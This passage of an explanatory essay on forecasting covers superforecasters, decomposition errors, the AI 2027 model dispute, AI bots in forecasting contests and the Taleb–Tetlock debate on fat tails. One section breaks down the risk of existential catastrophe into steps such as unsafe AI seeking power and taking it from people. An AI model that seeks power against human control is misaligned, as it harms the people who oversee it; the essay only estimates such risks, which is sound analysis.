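- An hour or so of training in probability, including advice to begin with a base rate, improved accuracy by about 10%.
- People who worked in teams were about 23% more accurate than people who worked alone.
- After each year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own.
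- A formula combined everyone's forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%.

The last adjustment is called extremising. Suppose several forecasters each say 70%, based on different evidence. Somebody who had all the evidence would be more confident than any of them, so the plain average is too cautious. One version of extremising squares the odds, so 70 to 30 becomes 4,900 to 900, or a probability of about 84%. If the forecasters had all relied on the same newspaper article, there would be no reason to go above 70%.

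The project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat its university rivals by 30% to 70%, and IARPA then dropped those teams. Its winning entry used both judgement and modelling, since people supplied the probabilities and an explicit formula combined them.

Some of the best forecasters in any large group are just lucky, and their scores should fall back towards the average the next year. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) report in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that the superforecasters' scores improved instead. Part of the improvement came from working with other strong forecasters, because the superforecasters had been put into elite teams. Mellers and colleagues also credit intelligence, open-mindedness and frequent updating. Superforecasters used more of the probability scale and paid more attention to details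 such as how much time a question allowed for an event to happen.

No forecaster could be an expert on every topic in the tournament, and expertise sometimes got in the way. Molly Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), describes Marc Koehler, a former American diplomat who had worked on China for years. He became a superforecaster, but at first he did badly on questions about China and better on questions about Africa, where he had never worked. Hickman, who forecasts with a group called Samotsvety, thinks detailed knowledge makes it harder to notice when events contradict your picture of a country. Koehler is only one case, but several other superforecasters told her the same about their own subjects.

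The most quoted result of the tournament is that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could see classified information. Mellers and colleagues attribute the figure to a 2016 comparison by Seth Goldstein and others. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, examined that comparison. The analysts' forecasts were the prices of bets in an internal prediction market with few traders, while the Good Judgment forecasts came from the project's best formula for combining forecasts. A market in which the project's own volunteers traded did about as well as the analysts' market, so much of the 30% may be due to the formula. It is still impressive that volunteers using newspapers and search engines could match professionals who had classified information.

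### Does knowing who gains predict what people do?

Few tournament questions test reasoning about motives separately from a forecaster's other skills. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this reasoning more directly. They gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts and asked them to choose what happened from a short list of possible decisions. The conflicts included artists occupying a museum to keep their state support, a dispute over nurses' pay, and countries quarrelling over a river.

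In the first of these studies, in 2002, Green asked 21 game theorists, who study mathematically how people with conflicting interests should act, for forecasts. He also tried role-play, in which students each played someone in the dispute and argued until they reached a decision, which became the forecast. The table combines several studies, which used between six and nine conflicts, so small differences mean little.

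| Method | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Experts, with no special method | 32% |
| Experts told to think through each side's position | 31% |
| Students told to do the same | 33% |
| Game theorists | 37% |
| Experts who listed similar past conflicts | 46% |
| Role-play by students | 60% |

In the two rows on thinking through each side's position, people who deliberately considered what everyone wanted did barely better than guessing, which counts against Tony's approach. Knowing the incentives is apparently not enough, because the outcome also depends on how each side reacts to the other. A union and management may both want to avoid a strike and still end up with one after a few offers that each finds insulting. Role-players act out those reactions instead of trying to imagine them.

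Experience helped when people drew on specific similar cases. Experts who could think of at least two similar conflicts, and had been directly involved in the closest one, got 60% of their forecasts right. Tony's old deals could help him in the same way if he compared the new deal with specific old ones and noted how they turned out.

The same few conflicts recur in this research, so one or two odd cases could shift the averages. Researchers also tend to pick disputes that make good stories, and if those have surprising endings, the tests are unfair to anyone who reasons from obvious motives. The game theorists also had only a short description, which wasn't enough to build a proper model.

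Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist, built a model that predicts behaviour from incentives. Experts estimate what each person in a dispute wants, how much power they have and how much they care, and the model calculates how they will bargain. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported in 1995 that its forecasts for the agency had been right about 90% of the time and were more precise than those of the analysts who supplied the estimates. Most of the forecasts remained secret, so outsiders could not score them as they could score a tournament. If Feder is right, incentives predict behaviour once somebody has worked out how they interact, which Fat Tony does not claim to do.

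### Small risks that add up to too much

Breaking a problem into parts, as that model does, is often called decomposition. Superforecasters like it, but Hickman warns that it can make a bad forecast look rigorous. In September 2022 she forecast whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She considered that he might die, retire, lose a power struggle or swap his title for "chairman". She gave each a small probability and calculated a 72% chance that none would happen. The crowd on the same platform gave 94%, and Xi kept the post.

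Hickman's arithmetic was correct, but the method is extremely sensitive to numbers that nobody can estimate. Suppose she had thought of 20 independent ways for Xi to leave office. If each has a 1.6% chance, the probability that he stays is 0.984²⁰, or 72%. If each has a 0.3% chance, it is 94%. Few people can intuitively distinguish 1.6% from 0.3%, and anyone with a good imagination can think of more ways. A base rate would have been a useful check, since general secretaries rarely leave office within any given four months.

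Multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for an event can push a forecast the other way. Hickman used two decompositions to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The first, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six steps, each conditional on the ones before. The second, by her colleague Jonathan Mann, uses the three things detectives look for: motive, means and opportunity.

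| Carlsmith's steps | Hickman's figure | Mann's steps | Hickman's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful enough AI is feasible | 80% | AI has the motive | 30.4% |
| People want to build it | 95% | AI has the means | 10% |
| Safe versions are harder to build | 80% | AI has the opportunity | 60% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power | 60% | One AI, or group of AIs, has all three | 95% |
| They succeed in taking it from people | 55% | | |
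| The result is an existential catastrophe | 80% | | |
| **All of the above** | **16.1%** | **All of the above** | **1.7%** |

The same person gave two estimates for the same event that differed by a factor of nine. Eli Lifland, another Samotsvety forecaster, pointed out that Carlsmith's version has only one route to disaster, so every extra step lowers the total. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. A model that listed everything that has to go right to avoid disaster would give a much higher estimate of the risk.

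Hickman's advice is to build several decompositions, average them with more weight on those that make most sense, and "then go with your gut".

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the average of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average. If one model says 90%, another says 50% and the event happens, they score 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13 on average, while a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. But one person's models share that person's blind spots. When Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had people guess the same fact twice, averaging the two guesses helped only about a tenth as much as averaging in a second person's guess, or about a third as much if the guesses were three weeks apart. The type of average also matters when the forecasts are far apart. Hickman's two figures for AI have an arithmetic mean of 8.9%, but a geometric mean (the square root of their product)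 of about 5%.

In at least one case, intuition seems to have become useful once people had to collect the facts first. In the 1950s Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers rate recruits on six separate traits instead of forming a general impression. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes and giving an overall score. He later found that this intuitive score predicted performance as well as the sum of the six ratings did, and far better than the old interviews had.

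That supports trusting intuition about Xi more than intuition about AI. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions on whether leaders will keep their jobs and learn the results within months, but nobody has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. If 16.1% "feels too high" to a forecaster, that feeling may only reflect what their friends believe.

### The argument over AI 2027

Lifland himself faced similar criticism. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group he belongs to, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group also published an accompanying model of when AI would be able to do all the work of a leading company's best programmers. One version measured AI by the length of the tasks it could complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person, and projected how quickly that length would double.

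Two months later a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. His central objection was to the shape of the curve. In many of the model's runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes seven months. All the doublings, however many, then fit into 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, at which point the curve reaches tasks of infinite length. The curve's starting point hardly changes that date. The next table uses these invented numbers to show how long AI would take to reach tasks that take a person a month of working hours.

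| AI can now do tasks of | If every doubling takes 7 months | If each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 52 months | 38 months |
| One second | 134 months | 61 months |

With the accelerating curve, starting from AI that is 3,600 times less capable delays the forecast by only 23 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of that curve, for which titotal found little evidence. He also complained that the curve fitted AI's past progress badly when run backwards, that a chart the authors had publicised did not come from the model, and that other curves fitted the same data but gave very different dates.

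Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of these criticisms and made corrections. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI able to do everything a person can could do tasks of any length, so progress by this measure must speed up at some stage. That is a fair argument for eventual acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or why each doubling should be 10% quicker. They also said they had used their judgement to choose the settings where data were scarce. In December 2025 they replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The revision doesn't prove titotal right about the date, since he had not offered one.

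The two sides also disagreed about whether a bad model is better than none. titotal accepted rough models in general, but objected that people were making decisions about their careers and savings because of this one. He thought its apparent rigour made it more dangerous than an admitted guess. Michelle Ma replied that people who ignore the model and carry on as normal are also acting on an assumption, that AI will develop slowly, and have even less evidence for it.

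Ma is right that nobody can avoid betting, but the model still has to improve the bet. The simplest alternative here was a straight continuation of the existing trend, and readers who saw both forecasts would at least have known how much the choice of curve mattered. The model's great advantage over a hunch was that a stranger could find its faults. If the forecast had said only "2027, we think", titotal would have had no model to criticise. However, many readers saw the date well before anyone had examined the model for faults.

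### AI joins the tournaments

AI systems now compete in forecasting contests. The forecasting website Metaculus has run a series in which a team of its best human forecasters, the Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Spring Results*, its report on the first contest of 2026, describes the method. The bots qualify on separate questions, so a lucky streak in qualifying doesn't count in the final comparison. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. Zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means the Pros typically gave about 1.22 times as much probability as the bots to what happened.

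| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Extra probability the Pros gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer gap was effectively a tie. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Human Pros still took the top four individual places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

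Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot by the company Preseen came third. In September an AI won for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Luck can affect the result a lot over fifty questions, so one win is weaker evidence of the bots' skill than the fact that they have closed the gap with the Pros. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville thinks language models are now close to competing with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete. However, he also works with Preseen.

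A third comparison is ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports its scores on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose models with no special tuning scored just over 61. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10, and 62.8 to about 0.14. Harford observes that both people and computers are much closer to random guessing than to perfection.

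The Forecasting Research Institute warns in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that its superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, and the adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's team and sells superforecasts, puts more weight on this problem in *Not So Fast* (2026). It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated, although teamwork and updating are a large part of what made them good. Both points are sound, despite the company's obvious interest. The company also cites Metaculus as evidence that people are ahead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026. The Metaculus contests use fresh human forecasts from a group that could read each other's comments, and their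 results now point to the same conclusion as ForecastBench.

### What an AI forecaster does

A typical system wraps a general-purpose language model in a series of steps. The one by Cassi, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, works roughly like this:

1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. The system retrieves recent information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.
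3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Metaculus publishes the full instructions for its own, simpler bots. Each bot gives a model a summary of the news and has it write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The instructions include a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". The bot runs the model five times and combines the answers. Much of this procedure is familiar from Tetlock's work, including the rule of predicting more of the same, which the average expert failed to beat. Favouring the status quo also suits the questions, since about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved as no.

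Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, each comparing two versions of a model, and the version that reasoned longer won every time. Adding more bots to a team did not always help, since averaging protects against picking the worst forecaster but also dilutes the influence of the best. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the ten best.

It is harder to tell how much of the bots' accuracy is their own. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms and already have a market price or crowd forecast. A bot can be very accurate by copying the market price, but that accuracy comes from the people who set it. Good Judgment notes that one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. *The copier line* (2026) compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the simple rule of repeating the market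 price. Of these, 442 did worse than the rule, and none demonstrably beat it.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they were certain of a cut and the market put the probability in the low 90s, in percent. The advantage was a few percentage points, and the firm reporting it employs the superforecasters. Still, it illustrates that when the market is wrong, a human forecaster is worth having alongside it and an AI that follows it.

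AI forecasters don't fit neatly into the categories of gut feeling, simple rule or explicit model. Their procedure includes rules that anyone can read, and they write pages of reasons. But the final probability comes from a network with far too many numbers for anyone to inspect, and the written reasons may not be what produced that probability. Harford remarks that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification". A bot's forecast resembles an expert's intuition in that respect, but a bot can answer thousands of questions, so people can soon judge from its record how far to trust it.

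That record covers only some kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and asks how far its skill extends to others, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers need conditional forecasts like this, but they are hard to score because only one election result happens. Taleb has a different complaint, that tournament scores give little information about the rare events that matter most.

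### Has any of this been useful?

During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. By Gardner and Tetlock's account, when he told his superiors, he heard back that the general knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes". Tetlock's successors have forecasts that work, but they have trouble finding anyone who uses them.

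*Why forecasting fails decision makers* describes conversations with dozens of British policy officials about forecasting reports. Most of the officials laughed and said they had no time to read the reports. The British government and the American intelligence agencies have both closed their internal forecasting markets.

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued that charities should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, had spent close to $100 million on it. For that money, he said, they should be able to point to decisions that forecasts had improved, as malaria charities can point to lives saved. He suspected that forecasting attracts money because clever people enjoy it and feel productive doing it. If it were valuable, he said, funders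 would be hiring teams to answer important questions instead of building more platforms.

The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that forecasts had influenced important decisions, but that he couldn't publish most of the details. He thought forecasting should be compared with think tanks, whose influence is just as hard to measure. He also argued, more modestly, that forecasts are worth collecting because they record who believed what. Governments may soon spend billions in response to AI's effects on jobs, and economists disagree with AI researchers about how large those effects will be. If both groups put numbers on their expectations now, officials can see in a few years whom to listen to.

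Tony would point out that the institute's head has a financial reason to believe in forecasting. The critic made the same point in his answer. He had also said at the outset that he would gain status if people thought forecasting useful, so he was arguing against his own interest. That makes him more credible but leaves open whether the confidential examples exist. Secrecy also weakens the case for tournament forecasting in a way it wouldn't for a weapons programme, because the appeal of tournaments is that outsiders can check the results.

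Other people in the debate blamed the organisations that use forecasts. One recounted watching organisations ignore strikingly accurate forecasts of product demand, late launches and budget overruns because acting on them would have required a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control. If that is typical, better Brier scores won't help much, and forecasters who want their forecasts taken seriously are the people who most need to understand incentives.

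The forecasts themselves may also be at fault. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024), by a co-founder of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, argues that tournaments encourage the wrong kind of work. Organisers need 30 or more questions to tell skill from luck, so entrants do best by getting each one roughly right and moving on. Even in a serious study of AI risk, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each. The resulting forecasts come with little reasoning, and an official who has to defend a decision can't do much with a bare crowd forecast of 23%. FutureSearch sells forecasts with reasons, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but titotal's critique illustrates how readers can scrutinise a model in ways that a number alone doesn't allow.

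One commenter on that essay replied that numbers alone are often enough. People use weather forecasts without knowing the model behind them, because the forecasters have a long record on the same kind of question. Where there is no such record, as with whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, readers can judge a forecast only by its reasoning.

Harford suggests that the process of forecasting can be more valuable than the forecast itself. Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, perhaps because extreme views hurt a forecaster's score. An official who asks an AI for a probability gets a good forecast in minutes but misses that benefit. But an official who would never have joined a tournament loses nothing by asking, and a forecast that once took a team of superforecasters weeks is now quick enough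 to try on ordinary decisions.

A randomised trial could show whether forecasts help officials make better decisions. Researchers would give forecasts to some officials but not others, then compare their decisions and the results. One economist in the 2026 debate knew of no completed trial like this, but was working on one.

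## Do forecasting scores measure what matters in a decision?

An official with an accurate forecast still has to weigh the probability of each outcome against the harm it would do. Tournaments score only the probability, so Taleb thinks a good score is useless for most real decisions.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, retells a story from *Fooled by Randomness* about a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably go up. The manager gets angry when he discovers that the trader has bet on a fall. The trader sees no contradiction, because he thinks a fall is less likely but would be much larger.

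In the version in OPM Wire's *That Time I Phoned Black Swan Author Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, the trader puts the chance of a rise at 70%. Suppose that the market will either rise by 1% or fall by 10%. The average change is then

0.7 × 1% − 0.3 × 10% = −2.3%

so he should bet on a fall, although he will lose that bet seven times out of ten. If the possible fall were only 2%, the average change would be +0.1%, and he should buy. His forecast of a 70% chance of a rise is the same in both cases. If it is well calibrated, his average Brier score is also the same, at 0.21.

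The trader still has to forecast, and he now needs to estimate the size of the fall as well as its chance. The size is probably harder to estimate because large falls are rare.

Taleb calls a yes-or-no forecast "binary" and contrasts it with a payoff, which can take many values, such as a company's profit or the number of people a war kills. He accepts that a probability is enough for some purposes, such as betting in a casino or predicting the result of a referendum or whether one patient will survive an operation. In other cases, people can forecast correctly and still be ruined.

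His example is a fund that bets on calm markets. Each day it gains 1 − x², where x is the size of the market's move, so it makes a little on quiet days and loses heavily on wild ones. The fund's managers forecast that the average daily move over a week will be below 1.

| Daily moves | Average move | Forecast | Fund's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | Right | +2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | Right | −18 |

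Taleb says that something like this destroyed XIV, a real investment product that collapsed in February 2018. He also describes how Morgan Stanley bet on a fall in American house prices in 2007. Its bets would pay out after a mild fall but lose money after a severe one. The bank was right that prices would fall but, by Taleb's account, lost $10 billion.

### What Tony bets on

Fat Tony returns as an investor in *Antifragile* (Taleb, 2012). According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the book, Tony bets that people who rely on predictions will go bust, and makes a fortune in the crisis of 2008. He looks for whatever is fragile, which in Taleb's usage means whatever loses from volatility, so he doesn't need to know what will set off the crisis.

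Fragility can be easier to judge than the future. A bank whose capital equals 3% of its assets fails if those assets lose more than 3% of their value, whatever the cause. A bank with 10% capital can survive a loss three times as large. You can tell that the first bank is more fragile without forecasting house prices or wars.

Tony can also make money while being wrong most of the time. Suppose he can pay $1 each month for a contract that pays $50 if the weaker bank fails that month. If the chance of failure is 3%, he loses his dollar in 97 months out of 100 but gains 50 cents a month on average. If it is 1%, he loses 50 cents a month on average. The bet is worth making only if the chance is above 2%, so Tony needs to estimate the probability, though a rough estimate may be enough.

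Alexander makes a similar objection. Buying protection against disaster is profitable only if other people sell it too cheaply, and he doubts that a whole category of investments has been mispriced for decades. Perhaps most people underestimate rare disasters, or annual bonuses lead bankers to sell the protection too cheaply. Either would give Tony an advantage, but he would have to show that it outweighed the premiums he paid while waiting. His success in the fictional parts of *Antifragile* isn't evidence of this, because Taleb chose when the crash came, as he chose how the coin landed.

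Someone who can't estimate the probability of a disaster may still be able to reduce the damage. Taleb writes that risk management is about changing the payoff "rather than making 'good forecasts'". For example, the weaker bank could raise more capital. Taleb's advice is good when protection is cheap, but the bank's owners still have to decide how much capital is enough.

### Fat tails

The chance of a disaster is a particularly poor guide to the likely damage when the damage has a fat tail. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, define a fat-tailed quantity as one where the largest observation is of the same order as the sum of all of them. Height has a thin tail because the tallest of 1,000 people accounts for little more than a thousandth of their combined height, whereas the richest could easily own half of their combined wealth.

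A common mathematical description of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds a threshold K is

P(X > K) = (L / K)^α

for any K above a minimum, L. The number α is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the losses that exceed K have an average size of K × α / (α − 1).

| Tail index | Average size of losses above the threshold |
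|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times the threshold |
| 2 | 2 times |
| 1.16 | 7.25 times |
| 1.1 | 11 times |

An index of 1.16 corresponds to the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth. With a bell curve, results that pass a threshold are usually only just above it. If 1% of results exceed it, they average about 15% above it.

Suppose two regions each have a 5% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. If war deaths have a tail index of 3 in one region and 1.16 in the other, such a war would kill 1.5 million people on average in the first and 7.25 million in the second. A forecaster who gives 5% for both regions is correct, but the forecasts leave out this difference in average death toll, which someone planning hospitals or evacuations would most want to know.

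The chance of an event and its average payoff can move in opposite directions. Taleb gives the example of venture capital, where riskier projects succeed less often but pay more when they do. In a lognormal distribution, a standard model of such returns, doubling the uncertainty (from σ = 1 to σ = 2) without changing the average return cuts the chance of an above-average result from 31% to 16%. But the average size of those results rises from 2.2 to 5.3 times the overall average return.

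Taleb uses the same mathematics to defend people who seem to worry too much. Psychologists have often found that people overestimate small probabilities, but many of the experiments used a fixed prize or loss, as in a casino. For that reason Taleb calls this another case of the ludic fallacy, according to CAIA, an association for investment professionals. With a tail index of 1.16, someone who treats a 1% risk as if it were 7% may be about right on the expected loss. This defence works only if people exaggerate the risks that have fat tails by roughly the right amount, and it doesn't excuse a wrong answer when the question was about the probability itself.

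A tournament could get closer to the expected loss by asking about several thresholds. Suppose forecasters think a war has a 5% chance of killing more than 1 million people, a 1% chance of killing more than 10 million and a 0.2% chance of killing more than 100 million. Expected deaths are then at least

1 million × 5% + 9 million × 1% + 90 million × 0.2% = 320,000

and the rarest outcome contributes 180,000 of them. If its true probability is 0.4%, it contributes twice as much. But 1,000 questions of that kind would produce about two such events at 0.2% and four at 0.4%, too few to tell who was right. The estimates that matter most are therefore the hardest to test.

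### From joint paper to public quarrel

Taleb and Tetlock once agreed about much of this. In June 2013 they warned, in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, that researchers and decision-makers often confuse yes-or-no predictions with open-ended risks. An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* gives the First World War as an example. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill 20 million people.

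*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a paper on AI forecasting, quotes another of their warnings, that nobody had worked out how to design a tournament that tests probabilities below 1%, and that running one could take centuries.

The Brier score would be a poor measure for such a tournament anyway. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and a forecaster gives it 0.01%. His estimate is too low by a factor of 100, but on average his score is only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, worse than a perfect forecaster's. A logarithmic score, like the one in the Metaculus contests, penalizes him far more when the event occurs. But a war that killed a million people and one that killed 100 million would still count the same if both passed the question's threshold.

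The collaboration ended badly. In *The Black Swan*, Taleb had praised Tetlock's finding that experts forecast poorly, but he scorned the later finding that some people forecast well. Tetlock suggested on Twitter that the first finding had suited Taleb's worldview and the second had undercut it. He also regretted that Taleb had adopted a "gangster ('Fat Tony') persona" there instead of debating.

Taleb's main attack came in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), which appeared online in July 2020 and in a journal in 2022. He and his co-authors were replying to Ioannidis and others who had criticised failed forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. They argue against single-number forecasts of fat-tailed risks partly because averages become reliable so slowly. They calculate that an average of 100 trillion observations from an 80/20 distribution is only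 about as reliable as an average of 30 from a bell curve.

Taleb and Cirillo had earlier estimated that pandemic deaths have a tail index below 1, in which case the theoretical average is infinite. The real average is finite because a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive. If the index were 0.9 and the maximum 8 billion deaths, pandemics that killed at least a million people would kill about 13 million on average. Even with this limit, the average depends heavily on a few enormous pandemics that may not be in the records.

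The article also gives a better argument than the January 2020 note for the claim that uncertainty makes an epidemic more dangerous. If infections grow by 15% a day, compounded continuously, they multiply by 90 in 30 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, they multiply by 20 or 403, an average of 212. Symmetric uncertainty about the growth rate therefore more than doubles the expected number of infections. The effect fades once many people are immune or start to avoid each other, but by then it may be too late for the cheapest measures.

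In the same article, Taleb and colleagues dismissed superforecasting as a "masquerade" because it uses "sports-like" tournaments to estimate the chance of passing a threshold. They prefer extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest past events to estimate how likely even larger ones are. The Dutch sensibly use it to choose the height of sea walls. It is less reliable if the process behind the events is changing, as the January 2020 note argued about pandemics.

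### Skill and the alarm threshold

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered that superforecasting was never meant to measure extreme risks. The intelligence tournament was supposed to help analysts with questions that would soon have clear answers, so its organisers chose events that seemed to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his colleagues compared dismissing the results to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

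They also used signal detection theory to argue that the two approaches are complementary. The theory separates a person's ability to recognise threats from their readiness to raise an alarm. Suppose an analyst gives every possible threat a danger rating. The harmless ones average 0 and the real ones average d, and the ratings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A more skilful analyst has a higher d. The analyst raises an alarm whenever a rating is above a chosen threshold.

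A threshold equal to d catches half of the real threats. If d is 1, 16% of the harmless cases also exceed that threshold, and if d is 0.5, 31% do. Tetlock and colleagues use a d of 1 for superforecasters and 0.5 for ordinary forecasters, but they call these values rough approximations and the resulting curves hypothetical.

Forecasters can catch more threats by lowering their threshold for raising an alarm, but false alarms then rise quickly. To catch 99% of real threats, the better forecasters would have to accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 96%. Superior skill is therefore much less useful to someone determined to catch nearly every threat.

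How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm they do and how much harm a missed threat would do. Tetlock and colleagues would leave that choice to policymakers and have forecasters concentrate on raising d. A pandemic planner and a bank's fraud team could use the same forecaster and set very different thresholds.

The figures are less reassuring when real threats are rare. Suppose ten out of 10,000 possible threats are real. To catch five of them, superforecasters would raise about 1,600 false alarms and ordinary forecasters about 3,100. Halving the false alarms would save a great deal of money, but officials would still act on hundreds of them for every real threat they caught. These estimates also assume that skill at ordinary questions carries over to very rare events, which Tetlock and colleagues admit nobody had tested.

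### Which threats deserve precaution?

A strict version of the precautionary principle would require governments to block anything that might cause a catastrophe until somebody proves it safe. Tetlock and colleagues object that this gives a veto to anybody who can tell a frightening enough story, and they mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as examples. If the possible loss is infinite, any chance of it above zero justifies any expense, and the same reasoning applies to every such story.

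Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims about risk are frivolous, so they demand "evidence of no harm" only for systemic risks that multiply. Their example is a calculation by Ioannidis and others that, for people under 65 in many badly hit places, the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 was about the same as that of a car commute. But unlike a car crash, an infection can spread to other people, so a thousand extra deaths in a month would almost certainly be due to the virus rather than car crashes.

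This filter is useful because people can often tell whether a harm spreads without knowing its probability, but it isn't enough on its own. Every new strain of flu can multiply, and most never cause a pandemic. Reasonable people disagree about whether a modified crop could spread through an ecosystem and ruin it. Governments can't prepare fully for every threat that passes the filter, so somebody has to decide which are plausible enough to come first. That decision is a judgement of probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

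Forecasts can also do harm by making people complacent. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* warns that leaders may treat a 3% chance as zero, or put off a decision until they have a better forecast. It also warns that tournaments cover only questions somebody thought to ask. It is far more valuable to notice that a danger has a one in ten chance, when everyone had implicitly assumed one in ten million, than to move a forecast from 40% to 43%. Tony's habit of looking for what might break could help find questions that tournaments miss, whether or not he is good at answering them.

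### The 2023 reply

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) rejected this attempt at reconciliation. They denied that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary, and said Taleb had refused to take part in the intelligence tournament for exactly this reason. The 2013 paper's abstract is closer to Taleb's account, since it stresses the differences and does not mention complementarity.

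Their new argument is that a small error in a probability can produce a huge error in the estimated size of an event. Suppose planners ask for the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and forecasters name one that has a 2% chance. The correct toll is 26% higher than the forecast if the tail index is 3, and four times as high if it is 0.5.

They also reject the language of false alarms. They argue that it works in medicine, but that counting correct warnings about wars makes little sense because a "war" may kill 200 people or a million. This is a fair criticism of the signal-detection figures, which treat every real threat as equally serious. But many responses to a threat are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a government closes its border this week, and those decisions can be right or wrong.

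Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. Tetlock's group had asked what an American president should have done in 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Each side chose an example that suited it. If preparing for a pandemic costs $5 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if one occurs, it is worth doing when the chance of a pandemic is above 5%. A rise from 1% to 10% crosses that threshold and changes the decision, but a rise from 15% to 17% doesn't because both figures are already above it. The threshold depends on the payoffs, which Taleb wants people to study.

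### Tournaments on human extinction

Tetlock has since tried to extend tournaments to the risks that Taleb says they can't handle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes scoring forecasts of near-term events that might be early signs of a catastrophe, such as a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills 600 million people. Forecasters could then build a record within a few years. But someone may be good at predicting naval skirmishes and still be wrong about how often skirmishes lead to world wars.

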